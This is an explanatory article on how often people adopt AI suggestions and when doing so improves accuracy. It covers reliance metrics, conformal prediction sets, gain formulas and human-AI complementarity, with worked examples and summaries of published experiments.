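# How often people adopt AI suggestions, and when adoption makes them more accurate

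## What does it mean to adopt an AI suggestion?

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model suggests an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist may look at a model's reading of an X-ray before making a diagnosis, and an annotator may look at the label a model proposes for a sentence. The person can accept the model's answer, ignore it, or pick one if the model offers several. Researchers study how often and when people accept these suggestions, and whether their decisions get better. The field borrows much from older psychology research on how people take advice from each other.

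In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) showed people photographs of common objects, shot from awkward angles, for 0.22 seconds each and asked them to pick one label from a list of twenty. Suppose a viewer thinks the object was a battery. If the model offers the single label "cellphone", the viewer can adopt it or stay with "battery". If the model offers "cellphone", "battery" and "book", the viewer's own answer is already on the list, and even someone who trusts the list completely still has to choose.

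A suggestion is an answer, or a set of possible answers, that a model shows to a person who makes the final decision. The adoption rate is the share of final answers that match the suggestion or, when the model shows a set, are in that set. The switch rate is the share of cases in which the person changes to the model's answer, counting only cases where the person's own answer differed from the model's.

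Both rates are meant to measure reliance, which means letting the suggestion determine one's answer. Reliance is a behavior, and it doesn't always match how much people trust the source. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank advisor but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

### Agreement is not influence

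The table below lists ten imaginary decisions. In each, the person names the object without help, then sees the model's label, then gives a final answer.

| Photo | True object | First answer | Model's label | Final answer | Matches the model? | Switched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | candle | candle | candle | candle | yes | no disagreement |
| 2 | book | book | book | book | yes | no disagreement |
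| 3 | sandal | sandal | sandal | sandal | yes | no disagreement |
| 4 | backpack | backpack | backpack | backpack | yes | no disagreement |
| 5 | bucket | bucket | bucket | bucket | yes | no disagreement |
| 6 | battery | candle | candle | candle | yes | no disagreement |
| 7 | bottle opener | battery | bottle opener | bottle opener | yes | yes |
| 8 | cellphone | book | cellphone | book | no | no |
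| 9 | bandage | bandage | blanket | blanket | yes | yes |
| 10 | bucket | bucket | backpack | bucket | no | no |

Eight of the ten final answers match the model's label, so the adoption rate is 80%. But for photos 1 to 6, the person had chosen the same label as the model before seeing the model's, so those six would have counted as adoption even if the model's label had stayed hidden. The person and the model disagreed only on the last four photos, and the person switched to the model's label on two of them, a switch rate of 50%.

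Accuracy did not change. The person's first answers, the model's labels, and the final answers were each right seven times out of ten.

The more accurate a person and a model are, the more often they independently reach the same answer. If each is right 90% of the time, both must be right, and therefore agree, in at least 80% of cases. A high adoption rate among skilled people using a good model is therefore close to the rate we would see if they ignored the model.

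*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that the final answer is the model's, given that the model's answer and the person's own answer differ. Under this definition, reliance is undefined when the two answers agree. Schemmer and colleagues also exclude cases of agreement, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows them.

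Switch rates exclude cases where the model's suggestion matches the person's initial answer, so they miss the effects of agreement. For example, a viewer who answers "candle" and then learns that the model gave the same answer may become more confident or stop looking.

### Three ways of measuring reliance

Most experimenters record participants' answers before and after the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found designs with two or more steps in 20 of them. The design comes from research on human advice, where psychologists call it the judge-advisor system. The "judge" answers alone, receives the advice, and answers again. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a person's profile, predicted one of two outcomes and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and predicted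 and rated again. The second confidence rating can show that the advice affected participants who kept their original answer, which a switch rate doesn't measure.

Asking for a first answer may change the behaviour under study. Someone who has committed to "battery" has thought about the photograph, but may also be reluctant to back down. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) notes that making people deliberate first can reduce their acceptance of wrong advice, but may also make them reject more right advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) defends the two-step format on the grounds that participants have less reason to engage with the task when the advice appears with the question, so researchers may measure an artificially high acceptance of wrong advice.

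How much the order matters seems to depend on time pressure. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), the order made little difference to accuracy or to the acceptance of wrong answers when people had no time limit. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's answer first were faster and accepted more wrong answers than people who saw it after answering, though accuracy stayed similar. Neither order is neutral, and the two-step experiment resembles a student checking finished homework against a chatbot, while the one-step experiment resembles an annotator seeing the model's label from the start.

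Using a control group that sees no advice avoids the problem, because nobody has to commit to an answer before seeing advice. For each of three tasks, Cresswell and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three groups of 50. One group got no help, another got sets of exactly three labels, and the third got sets of labels that varied in size. The difference in average accuracy between a group with help and the control group estimates the effect of the suggestions.

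Comparing people who had AI help with a control group that did not doesn't show how any single decision changed. If the group with help gets five more answers right per hundred, people may have corrected five mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected twenty and made fifteen new ones. The control group also provides a baseline for adoption. Researchers can check how often unaided people choose an answer from the set the model would have shown them, and only adoption above that rate needs to be explained by the model.

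Counting final matches requires the least data, only the suggestions and the final answers. It therefore suits software logs, which have no record of a first answer. The adoption rate is a measure of this kind. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls it the "agreement fraction" and also uses a "switch fraction", which corresponds to the switch rate.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a person's final answer matches the AI's, the match doesn't show whether they relied on the AI or used their own judgment. The paper adds that measuring agreement or switching requires a discrete answer with a known truth, which a long reply from a language model often lacks. Where the answer is a number, researchers can use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves toward the advice as a fraction of the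 gap between their first guess and the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of one half.

### Accepting the right suggestions

Accepting a wrong suggestion is called over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is called under-reliance. In the table, the person over-relied on the AI for photo 9, changing a correct "bandage" to "blanket", and under-relied on it for photo 8. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites findings that people make both errors with human advisors too, discounting suggestions when they should not and relying too heavily on poor ones.

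Definitions of over-reliance differ on photo 6, where the person and the model both mistook a battery for a candle and the final answer stayed wrong. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, this is over-reliance, because a wrong suggestion ended up as the final answer. Schemmer and colleagues don't count it, because the person would have made the same mistake alone. They think the distinction also matters ethically, because losing a right answer to bad advice is different from being unable to solve the case anyway.

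Their own measure consists of two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** takes the cases in which the first answer was wrong and the suggestion right, and gives the share in which the person moves to the right answer. Photos 7 and 8 qualify and the person moved once, so RAIR is 0.5.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** takes the cases in which the first answer was right and the suggestion wrong, and gives the share in which the person keeps the right answer. Photos 9 and 10 qualify and the person held firm once, so RSR is also 0.5.

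A person who always followed the model would score 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and a person who never did would score the reverse. Both ratios ignore cases in which the person and the model give different wrong answers. Such cases cannot occur with two labels but are common with twenty, and switching from one wrong label to another still raises the switch rate. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a rival approach, "technology dominance", which uses odds ratios instead of proportions. Researchers have not settled on a standard measure. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 16 report plain accuracy, 13 over-reliance, ten RAIR, nine RSR and eight under-reliance.

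Selectivity is how much more often a person accepts right suggestions than wrong ones. In the table, the person initially disagreed with the model four times and accepted one of two right suggestions and one of two wrong ones, so selectivity is zero. Counting all final answers that match the model's label can easily overstate selectivity. Here it gives 19 points, because the final answer matched six of the seven right labels (86%) and two of the three wrong ones (67%). Those 19 points come entirely from cases in which the person already had the model's answer.

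Experimenters face a similar difficulty. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice also did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. The paper therefore warns against concluding from the gain that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

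Guo and colleagues build this distinction into their framework. They compare a person's score with the best score anyone could reach by choosing, case by case, between the person's own answer and the model's. In the table that best score is nine out of ten, because both answers are wrong on photo 6. Nine is an upper limit that uses hindsight, since a real decision-maker does not know the true object. Reaching it means switching only on photos 7 and 8, a switch rate of 50%. The person in the table switched at the same rate, so they had no "reliance loss", the loss from switching too often or too rarely. Their whole shortfall of two answers is "discrimination loss", the loss from switching in the wrong places. Persuading this person to trust the model more or less overall would not address that problem.

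Complementarity means that a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. The ten decisions do not achieve it, because the joint result of seven right answers only matches the seven that the person or the model got alone. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as any mix of RAIR and RSR that achieves complementarity. They also explain that choosing between the two answers can be expected to achieve it only if the model's errors have a pattern that the person can recognise. If the errors are random, the best policy is to follow the model always or never, depending on whether the model or the person is more accurate on average.

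Complementarity compares a human-AI team only with the person and the model working alone, so it can make a poor team look good. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, observe that an unskilled person and a poor model achieve it if they perform less badly together than either does alone. The standard also ignores how large the gain is and how much time and effort it took, and nobody can calculate it until the correct answers are known.

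### From one answer to a set

A prediction set is a list of possible answers that the model outputs instead of a single answer. Its coverage is the share of cases in which the list contains the right answer.

Models that classify photographs usually give every label a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. These numbers often don't match how frequently the model is right, even though they look like probabilities. The simplest way to build a set of labels from them is to take the k labels with the largest numbers, which is called a top-k set. A top-3 set has three labels whether the photograph clearly shows a candle or is too blurry to make out.

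Conformal prediction adjusts the size of each prediction set so that coverage reaches a chosen level, such as 80%, on average. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the common version, which works with any trained model.

1. **Score.** Choose a number that is high when a label fits the photograph badly. The usual choice is one minus the model's number for that label, so a label to which the model gives 0.90 scores 0.10.
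2. **Calibration data.** Take photographs with known labels that the model did not see in training, and compute the score of the true label for each. Angelopoulos and Bates use 500 as a typical number; nine will do here. Sorted, the nine scores are 0.04, 0.07, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.94. The last belongs to a photograph on which the model gave the true label only 0.06.
3. **Threshold.** Add one to the number of calibration cases, multiply by the target coverage, and round up. Ten times 0.8 is 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.80.
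4. **Set.** For each new photograph, include every label that scores 0.80 or less. In other words, include every label to which the model gives at least 0.20.

Three new photographs show how these sets differ from top-3 sets.

| New photo | Model's three largest numbers | Conformal set | Top-3 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | candle 0.92, battery 0.04, bottle opener 0.01 | candle | candle, battery, bottle opener |
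| B | battery 0.48, cellphone 0.31, book 0.12 | battery, cellphone | battery, cellphone, book |
| C | bandage 0.36, blanket 0.29, sandal 0.22 | bandage, blanket, sandal | bandage, blanket, sandal |

The size of a conformal set thus carries information about how uncertain the model is, and the size of a top-3 set carries none.

The 80% coverage guarantee comes from ranking the scores. Suppose we rank the new photograph's score for its true label, which nobody knows yet, alongside the nine calibration scores, from smallest to largest. If the new photograph is the same kind of case as the others, its score is equally likely to be in any of the ten positions. In eight of them, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the set has an 80% chance of containing the true label.

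This argument doesn't require a good model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that a model that fits the data badly still gets the guaranteed coverage, but its sets are large. A set with all twenty labels has perfect coverage but is useless because it rules none out.

To compare the two kinds of set fairly, Cresswell and colleagues matched how often they contained the right label. Top-3 sets missed it on 6.5% of the calibration photographs, so the researchers used 6.5% as the target error rate for the conformal sets. On new photographs, the top-3 sets contained the right label 95.0% of the time and the conformal sets 94.1%. The conformal sets had an average of 1.68 labels, compared with three in the top-3 sets.

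### What coverage does and does not promise

The statement "this list contains the right answer 90% of the time" describes an average over many lists, but a person who reads it will probably apply it to the list on the screen. Suppose four fifths of photographs are easy and their lists contain the right label 95% of the time, while the remaining fifth are hard and their lists contain it 70% of the time. Overall coverage is 90%, but the list for a hard photograph is much less reliable than that figure suggests. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, find the same misreading in applied research that presents conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. Cresswell and colleagues also warn that the guarantee may not hold for the subgroup of cases that receive large sets, which are the ones where people most need help.

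The coverage guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration data. Specifically, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would leave their joint distribution unchanged. This assumption fails if the cases drift over time or if somebody selects them. Cresswell and colleagues criticize an earlier experiment by Babbar, Bhatt and Weller on these grounds. The experiment used hand-picked images, including some on which the model's top label was wrong, so the stated coverage no longer applied to the images participants saw.

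A conformal set does not show which of its members are more likely. Designers could add a ranking, but Cresswell and colleagues hid both the order and the model's numbers from participants, so that any benefit had to come from the list and its size.

The gap between adoption and influence is wider when the AI suggests a set of answers than when it suggests one, because a longer list is more likely to include the answer a person would have given anyway. If the model listed all twenty labels, the adoption rate would be 100%, but the list would have helped nobody. People who adopt from a set also have to choose among its answers, so they can still be wrong when the right answer is on the list.

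That last possibility disappears when the list has one entry. A prediction set with exactly one answer is called a singleton, like the conformal set for photo A, and a person who adopts it is right whenever the set contains the correct answer. Singleton frequency is the share of cases in which the prediction set is a singleton. It is zero for top-3 sets, which always have three entries, while for conformal sets it depends on the model, the target coverage and the choice of score.

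How often a method produces singletons, or sets with exactly one label, is different from its average set size, which engineers have mostly tried to reduce. A method that produces one label half the time and three labels the other half has an average set size of two, as does a method that always produces two. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Sun and Dobriban, 2025) introduces a score that penalises any set with more than one label, with a smaller additional penalty for set size. Compared with standard scores, it raised singleton frequency, sometimes by more than 20%, with little change in average set size. The score does not rule out empty sets, which can arise when no label passes the threshold, but they were extremely rare in the experiments.

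## When does adopting a suggestion raise accuracy?

Adopting a suggestion raises a person's accuracy only when it replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and lowers it only when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Whether adoption helps overall depends on how often each case arises and how often the person adopts the suggestion when it does.

### The gain from a single suggestion

Let p be the model's accuracy and h the person's unaided accuracy. People often struggle with the same cases as the model, so we split h into h₊, their unaided accuracy on cases the model gets right, and h₋, their unaided accuracy on cases it gets wrong. Let s₊ be the rate at which people switch to the model's answer when it is right and their first answer is wrong, and s₋ the rate at which they switch when the model is wrong and their first answer is right. In the previous section's terms, s₊ is RAIR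 and s₋ is one minus RSR. When the person and the model give different wrong answers, switching doesn't affect accuracy, so the calculation leaves those cases out. It also assumes that people keep any answer the model agrees with.

Only the model is right in p(1 − h₊) of all cases, and only the person is right in (1 − p)h₋ of them. The gain over unaided work is therefore

gain = p(1 − h₊)s₊ − (1 − p)h₋s₋

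The cases that both get right count equally toward p and h. So the cases that only the model gets right must exceed the cases that only the person gets right by exactly p − h. Substituting this into the formula gives

gain = s₊(p − h) + (1 − p)h₋(s₊ − s₋)

The first term is the effect of how often people adopt suggestions. It is positive whenever the model is more accurate than the person. The second term is the effect of selectivity, and it is zero when people accept right and wrong suggestions at the same rate.

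Suppose the model is right 75% of the time and the person 60%, with h₊ = 0.70 and h₋ = 0.30. Then in every 100 decisions, adopting the model's suggestions could correct 22.5 of the person's mistakes and replace 7.5 of the person's right answers with wrong ones.

| Switch rates (s₊, s₋) | Mistakes corrected per 100 | Right answers lost per 100 | Gain in points | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
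| 0.6, 0.6 | 13.5 | 4.5 | +9.0 | 69.0% |
| 0.8, 0.8 | 18.0 | 6.0 | +12.0 | 72.0% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 13.5 | 3.0 | +10.5 | 70.5% |

In this example, accepting more suggestions of every kind raised accuracy more than rejecting more of the wrong ones. That result depends on the model being 15 points more accurate than the person. Suppose instead that the model is right only half the time and the person is still right 60% of the time, with h₊ = 0.70 and h₋ = 0.50. Switch rates of 0.6 then lower the person's accuracy by six points. If the person cuts s₋ to 0.2, accuracy instead rises by four points to 64%, which is higher than either the person or the model achieves alone. Consulting a model that is less accurate than its user can therefore still help, but only if the user can tell when to ignore it.

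A model can also help people tell its right suggestions from its wrong ones by attaching a confidence score to each answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses signal detection theory to study such models. It finds that a less accurate model can help people more if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The formula shows the same effect, again with h = 0.60 and h₋ = 0.30. The model that was right 75% of the time gave a gain of 12 points when people accepted 80% of both right and wrong suggestions. A model that is right 70% of the time gives a gain of 13.4 points if its confidence scores lead people to accept 80% of its right suggestions and 20% of its wrong ones.

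### Beating the better partner

All three final accuracies in the table fall between the person's 60% and the model's 75%, as they must when the switch rates are equal. If s₊ and s₋ both equal s, final accuracy is h + s(p − h), which is a weighted average of h and p. Raising s therefore moves final accuracy closer to the model's accuracy but never past it.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove a related result for people who see the advice from the start and so never record a first answer. If a task has two possible answers, the model does better than chance, and people follow right and wrong advice equally often, expected accuracy rises in a straight line with the adoption rate and reaches the model's accuracy only at full adoption. For example, if the model is right 70% of the time and the adoption rate is 70%, expected accuracy is 58%.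 Following right and wrong advice equally often is a stricter condition than equal switch rates, because it counts all final answers that match the advice, and these also reflect what the person already knew.

When people can tell right suggestions from wrong ones, the adoption rate alone is a poor guide to accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if a model is right 70% of the time and people adopt 70% of its suggestions, final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which suggestions they adopt. In their hypothetical example, two kinds of explanation both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. The first lowers adoption from 50% to 30%, and people accept only right suggestions. The second raises adoption from 50% to 90%, and the suggestions people still override are all right. An experimenter who recorded only accuracy would rate the two kinds equally good.

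In a two-answer task, people who adopt a model's answers too rarely cannot be more accurate than the model, even if they override every wrong answer, because they must also override many right ones. To beat a model with accuracy p, people must adopt more than 2p − 1 of its answers. This minimum rises as models improve, from 40% for a model with 70% accuracy to 80% for one with 90% accuracy.

Shared mistakes also limit accuracy. If people could always tell which of the two answers was right, they would fail only where both were wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed p + (1 − p)h₋, which is 82.5% in the example. With the same individual accuracies of 75% and 60%, the limit would be 90% if the person and the model made mistakes independently, and only 75% if the person was wrong every time the model was. In that last case, choosing which suggestions to adopt could not raise accuracy above the model's,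 because the person would never have the right answer when the model was wrong.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) examines how such overlap affects people's use of advice. In its mathematical model, the benefit of assistance is the value of what the AI knows beyond what the person knows, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. The penalty comes from "correlation neglect", or treating the AI's advice as independent evidence when it partly rests on the same facts. For example, a doctor who reads a test result and then receives a recommendation that already takes it into account may count the result twice. When overlap is low, people benefit even from a weak AI. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes them less accurate, and only a sufficiently capable one helps. At high overlap, either the person alone or the AI alone always does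 better than the person with advice.

No fixed rule for when to adopt a suggestion, such as following whichever party is more confident, is safe in general. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning two parties' probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. This holds even when both parties' probabilities are calibrated, so that things given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Doing better requires knowing something about how the two parties' errors are related. The result still allows a guarantee for one arrangement, in which one party steps in only to fix the other's "obvious" errors.

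Another option is to let someone other than the person who gave the first answer decide whether to switch. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary advice with a procedure in which a person and a model answer independently and a second person breaks any tie. Across ten datasets, the model disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. People who received advice switched to the model's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong, whereas tie-breakers sided with it in 71% and 53%. By the formula, advice gains about 4.5 points and tie-breaking 8. Three points of that 3.5-point difference come from the amount term. Tie-breakers were only slightly more selective, but they had no first answer to defend and so agreed with a mostly accurate model far more often. Berger and colleagues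 measured a somewhat larger advantage for tie-breaking, 4.45 points. The procedure required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

### Too much reliance or misplaced reliance

The formula uses what the person could do alone as its reference point, while Guo and colleagues use the best that anyone could do with the same two answers. They imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the model's answer, and knows how often each is right in cases like this one. This decision-maker's average score is the "rational benchmark". The "rational baseline" is the higher of the two scores from always following the model and always following the person. The difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that combining the two answers could add.

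To separate the two kinds of loss, Guo and colleagues add a second imaginary decision-maker, who must switch exactly as often as the real person but can choose which cases to switch on. Reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and this decision-maker's score, and discrimination loss is the gap between this decision-maker's score and the real person's.

If the task in the running example has two possible answers and the ideal decision-maker always knows which party is right, the benchmark is 82.5% and the baseline is 75%.

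| Switch rates (s₊, s₋) | Final accuracy | Best accuracy with as many switches | Reliance loss in points | Discrimination loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 69.0% | 78.0% | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.8, 0.8 | 72.0% | 81.0% | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 70.5% | 76.5% | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Raising both switch rates from 0.6 to 0.8 reduces reliance loss by three points and leaves discrimination loss unchanged. Lowering s₋ alone reduces discrimination loss by three points but increases reliance loss by 1.5 points, because the person was already switching too rarely and now switches even less. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the two losses, though calculated separately, are hard to change one at a time.

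For real experiments, Guo and colleagues calculate the benchmark once as an upper limit, which treats each recorded case as fully known, and once more cautiously by grouping similar cases together. They reanalyzed three published experiments:

- **Hotel reviews.** Lai and Tan had asked people to spot fake reviews with a model's help. The model was so much better than the people that even the rational decision-maker gained very little from consulting them. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementarity.
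- **Law school admission questions.** Bansal and colleagues had found that people with AI help beat both the model and unaided people, but that explanations added nothing, and suspected over-reliance. In the reanalysis, people did rely on the model more than was ideal, but this cost them very little. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting the wrong suggestions.
- **Predicting re-arrest.** Fogliato and colleagues had found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered before seeing the model's prediction and people who saw it at once. The reanalysis found less reliance loss among those who answered first, and slightly more discrimination loss.

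The framework uses scores, which can weigh some errors more heavily than others, while the formula for the gain treats all errors alike. Hullman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doctor looking at a skin condition. If missing a melanoma would be very harmful, the doctor may be right to follow up on a possible melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely. That decision would usually count as an error if accuracy were measured by the number of right answers.

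### Conditions for synergy

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, ask when a pair achieves complementarity, which they call synergy. Their answer concerns only the cases in which the two disagree, and it has two parts:

- **Algorithmic Correction:** among suggestions that the person accepts against their own first answer, more are right than wrong.
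- **Human Correction:** among suggestions that the person rejects in favor of their own first answer, more are wrong than right.

For a two-answer task in which people never abandon an answer that the model shares, Campagner and colleagues prove that synergy occurs exactly when Algorithmic Correction and Human Correction both hold. This follows from the gain formula. Algorithmic Correction requires p(1 − h₊)s₊ to be larger than (1 − p)h₋s₋, which means that the gain over unaided work is positive. For assisted people to beat the model as well, the gain must exceed p − h. This is equivalent to (1 − p)h₋(1 − s₋) being larger than p(1 − h₊)(1 − s₊), which is Human Correction.

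When the model is more accurate than the person, only Human Correction needs checking, because the other condition follows from it. Human Correction is hard to meet. In the running example with switch rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the pair stays below the model's accuracy even though the person accepts most right suggestions and rejects most wrong ones, which many researchers would call appropriate reliance. Right suggestions are much more common than wrong ones, so the person rejects nine right suggestions per 100 decisions and only 4.5 wrong ones. If the person accepted 80% of right suggestions and only 30% of wrong ones, the pair would reach 75.75%, just above the model.

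Campagner and colleagues checked the conditions on seven sets of medical data, in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the model's diagnosis, and then made a final decision. Five of the seven used a simulated AI system. The last two columns of the table count decisions in which the clinician and the model initially disagreed.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Model alone | Final decision | Accepted suggestions: right / wrong | Rejected suggestions: wrong / right |
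|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46 / 21 | 202 / 238 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 12 | 71 / 102 |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 376 / 75 | 410 / 649 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 184 / 61 | 336 / 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 38 / 5 | 45 / 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 174 / 141 | 494 / 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 827 / 540 | 954 / 251 |

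Synergy appeared in the last three. In the other four, the suggestions were mostly right whether clinicians accepted or rejected them. The model was more accurate than the clinicians there, and Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong model leads people to rely on it too much and stop correcting it.

The counts don't fit that explanation well. In the knee MRI data, clinicians received 223 wrong suggestions after a right first answer and adopted only 21 of them. They received 284 right suggestions after a wrong first answer and rejected 238. These clinicians were still correcting the model's errors, and they missed synergy mostly because they rejected right suggestions. The other three failures look similar but less extreme.

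In the ulcerative colitis data, final decisions were right in 70 more cases than first answers were, but switching to the model's answer accounts for a net gain of only 33. The other 37 come from cases in which the clinician and the model initially agreed. In those cases, clinicians abandoned a shared wrong answer 52 times and a shared right answer 15 times, perhaps because they looked at the case again. A switch rate does not include these changes. Campagner and colleagues give a more general version of their theorem that allows for them, in which the margins of Human and Algorithmic Correction must both exceed the net harm from abandoning shared answers.

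### When the suggestion is a set

When the model offers several answers, the final answer can be right only if it and the true answer are both inside the set or both outside it. Let c be coverage, a₊ the adoption rate when the set contains the truth, and a₋ the adoption rate when it doesn't. Let q_in be the chance of picking the right answer when the choice and the truth are both inside the set, and q_out the same chance when both are outside. Then

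accuracy = c · a₊ · q_in + (1 − c) · (1 − a₋) · q_out

For a singleton, q_in is 1 and coverage is simply the accuracy of the single label, which is the case treated above.

When prediction sets have high coverage, answering from outside them can produce few right answers. If the sets contain the truth 90% of the time, it can produce at most ten right answers per hundred decisions, even for someone who does it at exactly the right moments. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) cites evidence that people fall short of this maximum. When people were free to answer from outside the set, cases where they were right and the set had missed the truth were less common than cases where they were wrong and the set had contained it.

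Suppose, then, that everyone answers from the set. The second term disappears and only coverage and picking matter. Let coverage be 90% at every set size, and let people pick correctly 60% of the time when a larger set contains the truth. If 30% of sets are singletons, accuracy is

0.9 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 64.8%

If 60% are singletons, it is

0.9 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 75.6%

Accuracy rises by 10.8 points, although the adoption rate is 100% in both cases and coverage is the same. It rises entirely because people no longer have to make a choice that they get wrong 40% of the time.

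The size of that benefit depends on how well people choose from the set. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two extremes. An "expert verifier" always recognizes the right answer if it is in the set, so accuracy equals coverage. A "random guesser" picks blindly from the set and does worse as the set gets longer. In the example, the verifier would be right 90% of the time whether singletons were rare or common. If the larger sets all had three labels, the guesser would be right 48% of the time when singletons were rare and 66% when they were common.

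Real people are somewhere in between, and their accuracy depends on which wrong answers remain in the set as well as how many. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) estimates this accuracy from the mistakes people make without help. Suppose that people who see a picture of a battery call it "battery" 60% of the time, "cellphone" 30% and "book" 10%. If the relative appeal of the remaining labels stays the same, removing "book" raises their accuracy to 67%, while removing "cellphone" raises it to 86%. That assumption often fails in studies of human choice, so Straitouri and colleagues also simulated the worst case, in which shortening the list doesn't help unless only the true label is left. Even then, with accurate image classifiers, the simulated people did better than they would have alone, because many of the sets contained only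 the true label.

For a given model and scoring method, however, the direct way to get more singletons is to lower the target coverage, so more sets miss the correct answer. In the example, going from 30% to 60% singletons would still raise accuracy, to 67.2%, if coverage fell from 90% to 80%. If coverage fell below about 77%, accuracy would be lower than before.

A similar limit applies to each individual set. In the example, the larger sets contain the right answer 90% of the time, and people pick it in 60% of those cases, so people are right 54% of the time overall. Replacing one of these sets with a single label therefore improves accuracy only if that label is right more than 54% of the time.

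## How often do people adopt a single suggestion, and can they tell right from wrong?

People adopt right suggestions more often than wrong ones, but in most experiments the difference is only 10 to 20 percentage points. The overall adoption rate varies far more, depending on the task, people's confidence in their own answers, and whether researchers count every final answer that matches the model's or only the answers that people changed.

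### Adoption of right and wrong suggestions

Before chatbots came into wide use, researchers were already finding only small differences between how often people followed right and wrong recommendations. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues asked 121 people whether they would lend money to twelve loan applicants. A model recommended the right decision for eight applicants and the wrong one for four. Participants followed 81.6% of the right recommendations and 64.9% of the wrong ones.

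Models tend to be wrong on hard cases, so people may adopt wrong suggestions partly because they find those cases hard too. Shaw and Nave (2026) avoided this problem in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* by deciding at random whether the AI would be right. They used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind easily. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

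Participants could open a chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short rationale. Of the 359 people in the first experiment, 121 had no chatbot.

People with access to the chatbot opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, their final answer matched the chatbot's 92.7% of the time if the chatbot was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People without access solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% of the puzzles for which the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5% of those for which it had the wrong one. These last two figures include puzzles on which they never opened the chat.

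Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. But the chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones people tend to give without help, so some of the 79.8% would have matched the chatbot's anyway.

We can estimate how often people switched answers by comparing them with the group that had no chatbot. The estimate assumes that the chatbot made no difference on puzzles where people left the chat closed, and that those who opened it would otherwise have done as well as the group without it. Under these assumptions, the chatbot's right answers corrected about 85% of the mistakes people would have made, and its wrong answers led them to abandon about 59% of the right answers they would have given. The gap between these rates is 26 points, compared with 13 for matching answers, so on this estimate people were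 more selective than the matching answers suggest.

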